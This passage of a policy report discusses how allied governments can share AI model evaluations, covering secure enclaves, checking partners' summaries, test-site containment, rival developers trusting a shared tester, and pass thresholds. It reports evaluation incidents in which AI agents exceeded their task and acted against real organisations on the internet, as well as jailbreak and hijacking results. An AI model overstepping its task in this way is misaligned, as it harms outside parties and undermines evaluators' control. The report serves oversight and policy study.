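3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Each releases its key only to an enclave that has passed the check.
4. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and collects the answers.
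5. The program sends out only the results that both sides agreed to release, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

Google DeepMind took part in a pilot of this method, which it announced in August 2026. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the non-profit OpenMined, reports that DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The audit research body AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and the Singaporean institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software the parties used to submit and approve material and run the test. The testers could not see the model's weights, and DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

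The method had developed slowly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) recounts how OpenMined's tools let outside researchers study viewing data from the French video platform Dailymotion in 2023 without seeing the data itself. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic, run on an enclave in an Nvidia H100 chip. That trial used only public material, with the old model GPT-2 standing in for Anthropic's and a public set of biology questions. It showed that the parts worked together but put nobody's secrets at risk, whereas both sides had secrets at risk in the 2026 pilot.

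The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an earlier generation. A leading model would need many chips working together inside the enclave. Agents are harder to test this way than answers to prompts, because they need tools and simulated networks, which would have to be inside the enclave or safely connected to it. The accounts of the pilot also come from its participants, who have reason to present it favourably.

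The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the company whose model was being tested also operated the machines. The encryption is meant to make this harmless, but researchers have extracted secrets from several makers' enclaves using physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator also has. Singapore might reasonably take this risk with ordinary safety prompts. A government with classified tests would probably want a third party to host the machines, though the developer would then worry about the security of its weights.

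Hiding the transcripts also makes faults in a test harder to catch. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, a wrong file name made a model fail a task it might have solved. A developer that cannot see the questions or the answers cannot point out such a fault, so the tester has to find it alone. The two sides could agree to let a neutral expert read the transcripts if the developer disputes a score.

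Both sides also have to consider what leaves the enclave. A test program could be written to hide pieces of the model in its results. In a simple question-and-answer test, the developer can limit this by capping the output size, since a large model's weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes and a page of scores needs only a few kilobytes. If the tester finds a way past the safeguards, they have to disclose it before the developer can fix it.

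Protected computing also cannot help if the obstacle is political. Kelly reported in September that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The White House wanted the American government to test first, and an enclave would not have changed that.

### What an ally can check from a summary

An ally will often get only a summary, perhaps a page naming the model, the broad type of test and the conclusion. The ally can check whether the figures are consistent with each other and with what it knows about similar models, but little else. It cannot tell whether the tester misread a log, swapped two labels (as someone probably did in the July 2025 exercise) or tested a different version from the one on sale.

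The most dangerous gap in a shared summary is a subject it leaves out. If a summary does not mention attacks on power stations, the tester may have found no danger, found one it cannot discuss, or never looked. Partners could agree on a fixed list of subjects and mark each one "tested", "not tested" or "result withheld". These labels would reveal little about the threats behind the tests but would show each ally where it still had to do its own testing.

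Allies can check a partner's test questions without seeing them in advance. Before the test begins, the tester could give its partners a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions. The fingerprint does not reveal the questions, but changing a single word would change it. When the tester retires the questions a year or two later, it can show them to its partners, who can confirm that they are the original ones and judge whether they were any good.

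An ally could also send one security-cleared expert to read a random sample of the transcripts. If the tester has scored 5% of them wrongly, an expert who reads 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 45%. A sample will therefore usually expose careless scoring, but could easily miss a single transcript in which the model did something alarming.

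If a tester has found a way past a model's safeguards but can't share it, an ally can ask for a demonstration. The ally chooses several requests that the model should refuse, and the tester returns the model's answers. If the model complies each time, the ally has good evidence that the method works without learning what it is. The tester might have to remove hazardous details from the answers, and the ally would have to trust that nobody had secretly switched off the safeguards.

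An enclave could give allies better evidence by producing a signed record of the test. A third government could check the record and confirm that an agreed program had produced the score from a particular model and a particular set of questions. That government would still not know whether the questions were hard enough or whether the test had drawn out the model's full ability.

SOG-IS members dealt with this last problem by examining the tester. An AI institute could let two partners watch it evaluate a model with published weights, where nobody's secrets are at stake. The partners could read every transcript, repeat the work and see how the institute handles doubtful cases. This would give them some reason to trust its summary of a secret test that used the same methods. The evidence would weaken as models and methods changed, so the five years SOG-IS allows between examinations would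 be much too long.

### The test site as a source of danger

A partner must also be able to contain the models it tests. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that some AI agents had gone beyond their task during a routine cyber evaluation in July and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and one model was responsible for almost all of it. The institute's security staff noticed unusual activity, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm, but admitted that in several cases they had come close to causing it.

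UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Evaluators commonly take both steps, and the institute did so to see what the models could do at their most capable. It concluded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved and had lacked monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It could not be certain whether the agents had understood that their actions were real.

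UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on its security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

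Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents in an evaluation involving the private company Trajectory Labs tried to interfere with the research group's website but reached no private data. The following month, Australia's government published the guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, practise emergency shutdowns and not rely on prompts or a model's own safeguards for containment.

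These incidents complicate the case for secret testing. Testers often turn off safeguards on the models that most need a closed site, and a site closed to most outsiders has fewer people to notice weak containment. Cutting off the internet would make a test safer but less like a real attack. An ally that sends its model or secret tests to a partner's site should therefore ask how the partner confines and monitors agents, as well as how it prevents theft. UK AISI's published account of the incident did not reveal a developer's weights or a government's knowledge of threats, so allies can report accidents publicly while keeping their tests secret.

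## Can rival companies trust a shared tester?

A developer that trusts a test site to keep out thieves may still worry about the site's other customers. A shared AI tester would see unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, perhaps within weeks of each other. Each company could fear that its secrets would reach a rival, for example through an employee who changed jobs. It might also expect the tester to be more lenient with companies from the tester's own country. Publication is another reason to worry, because a score in a government report can increase or reduce sales. The same score can also both help and hurt a company, because a model that breaks into a simulated company network looks capable to customers but dangerous to regulators.

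Aircraft makers have similar worries, yet competitors have shared wind tunnels for decades.

### A wind tunnel for competitors

An aircraft manufacturer that distrusts the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW) in Cologne has few alternatives, because only ETW and a NASA tunnel can reproduce full-scale flight conditions, according to DW's *Simulating flights*. Engineers blow gas past a scale model to predict how the full-sized aircraft will fly. The flow depends partly on the Reynolds number, the ratio of the gas's inertia to its internal friction, which is lower for a small object than for a large one. In an ordinary tunnel, a 1:22 scale model therefore behaves as if the air were too sticky. ETW uses nitrogen at temperatures down to −163°C and pressures up to 4.5 bar to make the gas denser and less sticky.

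The idea for the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW) came from NATO's aerospace research advisers, who began discussing it in 1963. According to ETW's brochure *European Transonic Windtunnel*, France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands agreed to pursue it together ten years later. They founded the company in 1988, and it has been fully operational since 1995. *ETW*, a lecture by two of its managers (Dietz and Wright, 2016), shows how the four countries divided the costs and shares.

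| Country | Share of construction costs | Original shareholding | Later shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 28% | 31% | 45% |
| France | 28% | 31% | None |
| Netherlands | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The shares now belong to the German and Dutch aerospace research centres, the British government and the British defence company QinetiQ, according to ETW's *Company Profile*. These owners nominate the supervisory board. No airliner manufacturer owns shares, although Airbus has large factories in both Germany and Britain.

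ETW is a non-profit company that charges customers the same prices worldwide. Those prices cover operation, maintenance and small investments to preserve the tunnel, but no interest or depreciation on the original investment. Customers therefore do not have to repay the construction cost of about €330 million, or €11 million a year if spread over 30 years. Governments that set up an AI tester on these terms would have to explain to taxpayers why they were subsidising tests for some of the richest companies in the world.

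#### Keeping customers apart

Three customers can work at the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW) at once, according to the *ETW User Guide* (Walter, 2004). Each has its own room for preparing the model, a bay for mounting it and a room for analysing data. Magnetic cards open the doors, and every test gets new access codes. Each analysis room has a door to the main control room, which ETW keeps locked unless that customer's model is in the tunnel.

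Each customer also has a separate computer system, which stores test data on removable disks or tapes. Staff lock these away when no authorised person is using them. During a test, the data stay on their own section of the network and travel mainly through optical fibre, because other cables give off signals that an eavesdropper could pick up. The customer's staff can inspect the connections. For especially sensitive work, ETW can shield a whole computer system against electromagnetic leaks. ETW's *Services & Systems* page still describes the same separation of rooms and data.

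Everyone ETW assigns to a test is an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A customer that wants to reveal less can prepare its model and analyse its data without the staff's help. But an engineer who has seen one company's wing perform badly will still remember it when testing a competitor's model, so the customer still has to trust the staff's discretion.

ETW's public rules do not specify who legally owns test results, so each contract presumably settles this. In practice the customer controls them. ETW delivers a report to the customer, normally within six weeks, and its *Code of Conduct* (2017) forbids staff to use confidential information for any other purpose, including publicity, without the owner's permission.

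#### Who has used it

A newsletter from the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW, 2016) describes tests for Airbus and Boeing, which compete for nearly every large airliner order, and for Bombardier and Dassault, which both make long-range business jets. ETW's *Press Releases* add the American companies Aerion and Otto, and report that Boeing gave ETW and a German partner an award in 2018. The directory entry *European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW)*, from Germany's main research funding body, DFG, lists 60 external users a year, 18 of them from outside the EU.

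Boeing's presence is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because the company brought a model of the 787, which had been in airline service since 2011. It wanted to link earlier wind tunnel data with measurements from real flights. A competitor would have learned less from that than from tests of an aircraft still being designed. Bombardier took a bigger risk by testing its Global 7000 and 8000 jets early in their design, years before any customer could fly in one.

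#### The German–Dutch tunnels

Germany and the Netherlands have also run wind tunnels together since 1976, through a non-profit foundation called DNW. It has six tunnels at four sites and about 125 staff, according to *50 years of German-Dutch Wind Tunnels* (2026), a press release from the German aerospace centre, DLR. Its customers have included Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and the Chinese state manufacturer COMAC. DNW has tested both the Airbus A320 and its COMAC competitor, the C919.

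Not everyone regards DNW as neutral. In Mooyman's *Investeren in beste windtunnels ter wereld*, an interview from DNW's fortieth year, then-director Georg Eitelberg said Boeing thought DNW was too close to Airbus. Boeing usually went to NASA and came to DNW for particular studies, such as noise. Others asked why Europeans should help China build a competing aircraft industry. Eitelberg replied that Airbus also had factories in China, that DNW produced only measurements, and that it did no military work for Chinese customers. He added that DNW would have been in difficulty without its Brazilian and Chinese business.

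That dependence probably protects secrets as well as the locked doors do. Joost Hakkaart, a current DNW director, told Aerospace Testing International in August 2026 that DNW shares its experience of measurement techniques with customers but never its experience of their designs. He said that recommending a change to one customer's aircraft because DNW had worked on another's "would kill us". A government AI institute that leaked a secret would lose developers' cooperation, but not its budget.

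### Where AI differs

Hakkaart's distinction between methods and designs would be hard to maintain in AI. Suppose a tester finds a new way past the safeguards on one company's model. The tester would want to try the same method on every other model and warn any company whose model failed. But a competitor that received the warning might guess whose safeguards had failed first.

ETW also avoids the most contentious part of AI testing, which is judging the product. It measures drag and lift, and the manufacturer decides what to do about them. Governments want an AI tester to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and they may delay its release as a result. The tunnels therefore show that rivals will share equipment and staff when each customer controls its own results, but not that rivals will accept a shared tester's judgment of their products.

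So many of the leading developers are American that a shared tester would mostly be examining one member's companies. If Europeans had most of the votes, American companies might suspect the tester of being harsh to slow them down. Governments have already used another kind of safety review, aircraft approval, in trade disputes. If the United States dominated the tester, a smaller developer such as France's Mistral could suspect it of being lenient towards American companies. Both sides might read the same published score as evidence of the bias they suspected.

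### American tests of Chinese models

The best public evidence on national bias comes from the American testing centre's evaluations of Chinese models. China is not an ally, so the centre was probably more tempted to be unfair than it would be with a French or Canadian developer.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025) summarises the first of these evaluations. The centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

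| What the centre measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Obeying malicious requests after a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model 94%, American models 8% |
| Obeying instructions planted to hijack an agent | DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely than leading American models |
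| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models four times as many as American models |

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre belongs to his department, and NIST calls it a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An organisation with a duty to promote American industry had therefore evaluated that industry's competitors, and Lutnick had used the results to promote American AI.

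The centre's instructions were also lopsided. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The centre must assess American systems too, but NIST mentions no similar duty to publish the results. The choice of subjects also limits what a test can detect. A test that counts the Chinese Communist Party's claims can show that a Chinese model repeats propaganda, but not whether an American model is biased towards Washington.

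A tester with a motive to be unfair may still measure correctly. DeepSeek publishes its weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun those tests. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists several of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified for programming and AgentDojo for resistance to hijacking.

Later evaluations also include findings that someone promoting American models would have left out. In May 2026 NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models in ability. But it also compared DeepSeek's cost with that of the most competitive American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In July, NIST noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might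 resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. NIST's full assessment found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released only five months earlier. Z.ai had not published any cyber results of its own, so the American test gave buyers information that the developer had not.

DeepSeek cannot check whether two of the nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 were fair, because their questions were not public. One was a programming test that the centre had written itself. The centre also expanded the set of questions in its censorship test when it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025, and NIST warned readers not to compare the scores directly with the earlier ones.

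On balance, the measurements look more trustworthy than the way officials presented them. News reports can drop the qualifications from even a careful summary. NIST wrote that the best American model had won on "almost every benchmark", but Tom's Hardware reported that American models had won on all of them.

The centre can partly remedy this by working with a second government, as it did when it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI. In that evaluation, the leading American models reached step 28.5 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Britain has no direct stake in whether American or Chinese developers win, but it is a close ally of the United States. A Chinese company would probably not consider it neutral, although a Canadian one might.

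### Britain's agreements with developers

UK AISI mostly tests foreign companies' models, so it has less reason to protect a national champion. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. Britain has a different conflict of interest, because its government wants these companies to invest in the country.

In 2025 the British government published voluntary memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover cooperation with UK AISI on security research as well as broader economic aims. OpenAI's, for example, includes investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services. A government that hopes a company will build a data centre may not want its own institute to embarrass that company, even if nobody tells the institute to hold back.

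The memoranda do not set a minimum testing period before a release, a standard level of access or a common rule on publishing results, and any more detailed arrangements are not public. OpenAI therefore cannot easily tell whether UK AISI examines Anthropic's models as closely as OpenAI's. In September 2026 UK AISI clearly did not, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. A company that cooperates is at a disadvantage if testing delays its launch or uncovers an embarrassing fault.

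### Safeguards and their weak points

A shared tester could offer every developer the same terms, as ETW does with its charges, but equal prices would not guarantee everyone a test slot. DNW is so busy that it turns some customers away, and a developer that releases a model every two or three months could not wait long. The tester would need a public rule for who goes first.

Developers also have to accept equal terms. Suppose two models each have ten serious weaknesses. One company lets testers study the weights, and they find eight. The other lets them use only an ordinary interface, and they find four. If the tester publishes only those counts, the more open company's model will look more dangerous. The tester could require the same access from everyone, but without legal powers it might have to settle for what the least willing company would allow. If access differs, the tester should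 publish the level of access next to every result.

A shared tester's fees should not depend on the result, just as a wind tunnel charges the same whether the wing is good or bad. But Dietz and Wright stress that ETW needs enough work from a variety of users to survive. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so an AI tester could lose a fifth of its income if one left, which could put it under pressure to please them. Government funding would remove that pressure, but it would make the tester more dependent on ministers, who may favour particular companies.

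Assigning testers at random would stop developers from picking a lenient one, the way some medical device makers did, but it works poorly when there are few testers. If five teams were qualified to run the most difficult cyber tests and three of them were American, an American developer would get an American team 60% of the time. Barring teams from testing their own country's models would leave the two non-American teams to examine nearly every leading model, and developers would soon know both teams well.

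Separate teams for each developer would be the closest equivalent to ETW's locked rooms, but they would require more of the scarce experts. If UK AISI split its technical staff into five teams, each would have about 20 people and would need its own specialists in biology, cyberattacks and safeguards. The teams' methods might also diverge, which would make the companies' results harder to compare. A compromise would be to separate the people who handle a company's secrets from those who write the tests and check the scoring. The second group could work across all the companies and see transcripts without developers' names, although a model's style may reveal its developer.

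A rule on publication is probably the most important safeguard, because it limits what anyone can gain from a biased result. ETW's customers can keep their results private, but if AI developers could do the same, the public would see mainly the good ones. Under a better rule, the list of tests would be fixed in advance, and the tester would publish every company's results in the same format, good or bad. Developers could ask the tester to remove trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses, but could not block the rest.

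In its 2025 agent exercise, the Network instead identified two of the models only as E and F. This prevented anyone from using their scores in advertisements, but it also prevented a hospital from using them to choose between the models. A tester that publishes names can leave out rankings and boasts, but it cannot stop a minister from adding them at a press conference.

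## Who decides what counts as passing?

Allies can accept a test score as accurate and fair and still disagree about whether it is good enough. The score measures how often a model completed a set of tasks. Whether the model passes also depends on how much danger a government will tolerate and how it treats uncertainty, and governments can't settle either question by testing.

### One score, three verdicts

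Suppose an institute gives a model 100 dangerous tasks, such as stages of a cyberattack, and the model completes 60. Because 100 tasks are only a sample, the model's true success rate could be higher or lower, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. Three governments accept this result, but each has its own pass threshold.

| Government | Highest success rate it allows | Figure it compares with that limit | Verdict |
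|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 45% | The score, 60% | Fail |
| State B | 65% | The score, 60% | Pass |
| State C | 65% | The top of the interval, 69% | Fail |

More testing could change State C's verdict but probably not State A's. If the institute ran 400 similar tasks and the model again completed 60%, the interval would shrink to about 55.1% to 64.7%. State C would then pass the model, but State A would still fail it because even the bottom of the interval is well above 45%. States B and C disagree only about how to handle uncertainty, whereas State A accepts less danger than either.

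State C's rule protects it against passing a dangerous model that completes few tasks by chance. A model with a true success rate of 70% should fail in both B and C, but in about 16% of tests it would complete 65 tasks or fewer, and State B would pass it. To pass in State C it would have to complete 55 or fewer, which would happen about once in a thousand tests. But State C also rejects many models it would want to accept. If the true rate is 60%, State C fails the model about 82% of the time and State B about 13%.

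Governments also need a rule on retesting. If State B let a developer take four tests with fresh tasks and keep the best result, the model with a true rate of 70% would pass about half the time (1 − 0.84^4 ≈ 0.50).

A limit of 65% is meaningful only for a particular test. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, one model solved about 68% of one set of hacking tasks and about 10% of another, so it would have failed on the first set and passed on the second. Governments that want common thresholds therefore need common measurements first. The Network has started with measurement, and its best-practice guide does not cover how to interpret results.

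### One audit for several regulators

Medical-device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits but reach their own verdicts. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a manufacturer can have one audit that covers the rules of all five countries.

The five countries' regulators govern the program through a council. Other authorities can take part as observers or affiliate members (Bouchra 2026, *Medical Device Single Audit Program*). The observers are the EU, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization, which can comment on the council's decisions but do not have an equal say in them. Affiliate members, including Kenya and South Korea, take no part in decisions but use the audit reports, which they have to get from the manufacturers. Nine of the AI Network's ten members therefore already have some role in the program, and the tenth,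 France, belongs to the EU.

#### From the auditor to the report

Manufacturers choose and pay "auditing organisations", usually private firms, to carry out the audits. The five regulators recognise these firms jointly, so a firm cannot be acceptable to Canada but not to Japan. MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes a four-year cycle in which the regulators assess each firm every year. The regulators also watch the firm's auditors at work in a factory, without coaching them or collecting information for them, and afterwards judge the auditors, not the manufacturer. A new firm must undergo three of these "witnessed audits".

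Auditors start from ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality. They then add the national rules of each member country where the manufacturer sells or plans to sell. Their public manual links every task to a clause of the standard or to a country's own requirement. The regulators could therefore share an audit without first making their laws identical, although similar laws help. According to the certifier DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026.

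Every fault gets a grade on a common scale. The Global Harmonization Task Force, an international group of regulators and trade associations, published the scale as non-binding guidance in *Quality management system* (2012). Before then, auditors usually called faults "minor" or "major". *Grading Nonconformities* (Winter, 2018), a presentation by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the scale's aims, which include finer grades and leaving each regulator free to make its own decisions.

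| Effect of the fault on the device's safety or performance | First occurrence | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 2 |
| Direct | 3 | 4 |

SAI Assurance, an Australian certifier, explains these starting grades. Greenlight Guru, which sells software to device makers, adds that the grade rises by one point if the manufacturer has no written procedure, and by another if a faulty device was released as a result.

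A hypothetical manufacturer shipped a batch of catheters after a failed sterility check. The fault is direct and new, so it starts at Grade 3, and releasing the batch raises it to 4. The auditor then finds that the company has no written procedure for checking a supplier's plastic. This fault also starts at 3 and rises to 4, so the report contains two Grade 4 faults.

According to *MDSAP Audit Findings*, a discussion among quality managers, auditors must alert regulators quickly if they find one Grade 5 or three Grade 4s. South Korea uses a stricter limit when deciding whether to inspect a factory itself. It normally exempts manufacturers with an MDSAP report from on-site inspection, but it sends inspectors if the report contains one Grade 5 or two Grade 4s. The Korean ministry can therefore accept every grade the auditor gave and still decide to inspect the factory.

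#### What each regulator does with it

| Country | Use of the audit report or certificate |
|---|---|
| United States | Replaces routine inspections; can help to lift an import alert or close some warning letters |
| Canada | Requires the certificate before it will license a product |
| Japan | Can review documents instead of inspecting the site |
| Brazil | Uses the report to issue the manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need |
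| Australia | Accepts the report, but still asks for certain assessments before it approves a product |
| South Korea | Waives its inspection if the faults stay within its own limit |

These uses come from the certifier TÜV NORD (a different company from TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants) and from regulators' presentations at a workshop in March 2026. The auditing organisation decides whether to issue a certificate, but regulators do not have to agree with its decision. A regulator that finds a breach of its own rules in the same report can take action. For example, when Brazil receives an urgent alert, it can suspend the product or send its own inspectors.

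#### Has it worked?

Manufacturers were slow to join. By July 2015, eighteen months into the pilot, only 45 sites were taking part, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. By March 2026 there were 7,646 active sites and 15 auditing organisations. In *Using MDSAP in reliance*, Ishibashi (2026) counts 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. An FDA official told the same workshop that participating firms accounted for 37% of medical-device import entries into the United States in 2025, and 59% in the highest risk class.

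Some of this growth came because Canada closed its own audit scheme in 2019 and now requires MDSAP. Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025) identifies Canada as the only country that requires it.

In a 2024 Japanese survey reported by Ishibashi, 85% of organisations said the program had reduced the number of audits on their premises, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit. These figures are rough, since the percentages would fit a sample of just 40. Fewer audits apparently do not always mean lower costs, perhaps because a single audit that covers five countries takes longer.

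The evidence on quality is weaker. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the council concluded in 2017 that the three-year pilot had shown the program to be viable, but the council was judging its own program. Neither the participation figures nor the survey shows whether private auditors find as many faults as government inspectors would. Somewhat better evidence is that regulators keep using the reports and more want to join. At the program's forum in Kyoto in June 2026, Britain and South Korea expressed interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

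#### What the audit leaves out

An MDSAP audit examines how a company designs, buys, makes and checks its products, and how it handles complaints. It does not determine whether a new heart valve works or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Each country still decides for itself whether to approve the device. McCarty (2025) notes in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits* that the FDA cannot use the audits for decisions before a product goes on sale.

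The regulators have therefore shared the less contentious part of the work. The equivalent for AI would be a joint audit of a developer's safety procedures, covering who can stop a release, how staff report incidents and whether the company follows its own policy. Allies could probably agree on that sooner than on whether a model is safe to release. But a developer with excellent procedures could still produce a dangerous model, so the allies would also need to test the model and decide how to interpret its score.

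MDSAP's regulators also already had the power to ban a device or refuse a licence, and the shared audit gave them better evidence for those decisions. Most of the Network's governments have no comparable decision to make about a frontier model.

### AI rules as they stand

The European Union has the strictest rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can demand further safeguards if one of its own evaluations raises serious concern.

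The Act sets no limit on how many dangerous tasks a model may complete. An accompanying voluntary code of practice asks developers who sign it to define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. The code is stricter about measurement, requiring evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. European law therefore leaves the developer to propose a threshold and the Commission to challenge it.

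Britain has no binding law on the safety of frontier models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps and put first the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm. It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when UK AISI and a company reach different conclusions about a model. The committee believes government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament for the decision. UK AISI, however, had written in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", though it hoped that best practice could later inform formal standards.

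American federal standards are mostly voluntary, as in the White House Accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes another document from the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Yet the government has also stopped or delayed models without publishing its criteria, so a developer can fail a federal test without knowing the threshold.

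California goes further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to such a catastrophe, but the state does not choose those thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter around the world, which is plausible because many leading developers have their headquarters there.

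South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no score that a model must meet. The country's medical-device ministry applies a numerical rule to foreign audit reports on factories that make devices such as catheters, but South Korea has no similar rule for AI.

| Jurisdiction | Duty on developers to manage severe risks | Government power to require a test | Who sets the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, by law | Yes | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission |
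| United Kingdom | No specific law | No | The developer |
| United States | Voluntary federally; some state laws | No general power | The developer, though the government has intervened case by case |
| South Korea | Yes, for the largest models | None clearly stated | Mainly the developer |

### How developers set their own thresholds

Governments encouraged this arrangement. Before the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Most leading developers now have a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the protections each one requires.

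OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. The framework describes these levels in words and doesn't define them by percentage scores, so if a model completed 60 of 100 tasks, OpenAI's staff would still have to judge whether that amounted to "High".

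A model can cross such a threshold without failing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models have crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the companies responded with stronger protections. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Anthropic treated uncertainty much as State C does, but still released the model.

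Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks when a new danger appears, but they also lose money when a threshold delays a product. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may make commercial sense, but a second high-risk model does not reduce the danger to the public.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments setting the safety standards. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. A commitment to "human-centred" AI, like other broad principles, does not specify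 the threshold a model must meet to pass.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
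- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Three of these four could support common measurement. For instance, independent experts need access and methods, and incident reports are more useful if everyone defines an incident the same way. None of the four contains a threshold. "Step in" could mean that a person can switch a model off within a second or within a day, so two governments could sign the same sentence with different limits in mind.

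UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and they may be more exact. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers. The target for agreement is the G20 summit in November 2027, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham accepts that governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which has no timetable. This weakens Britain's negotiating position, since it will be asking others to accept rules it has not imposed at home.

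The G20 is also a very different group from the Network, as it includes China, India and Russia but not Singapore or Kenya. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20's most recent agreement on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which members issued in North Carolina in September, focuses on productivity and growth. There is some sign of common ground with Chinese experts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends that capability thresholds be in place before release wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and calls for test evidence that different countries can compare and review. But the report gives its writers' views, not the Chinese government's.

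### Common thresholds or national verdicts?

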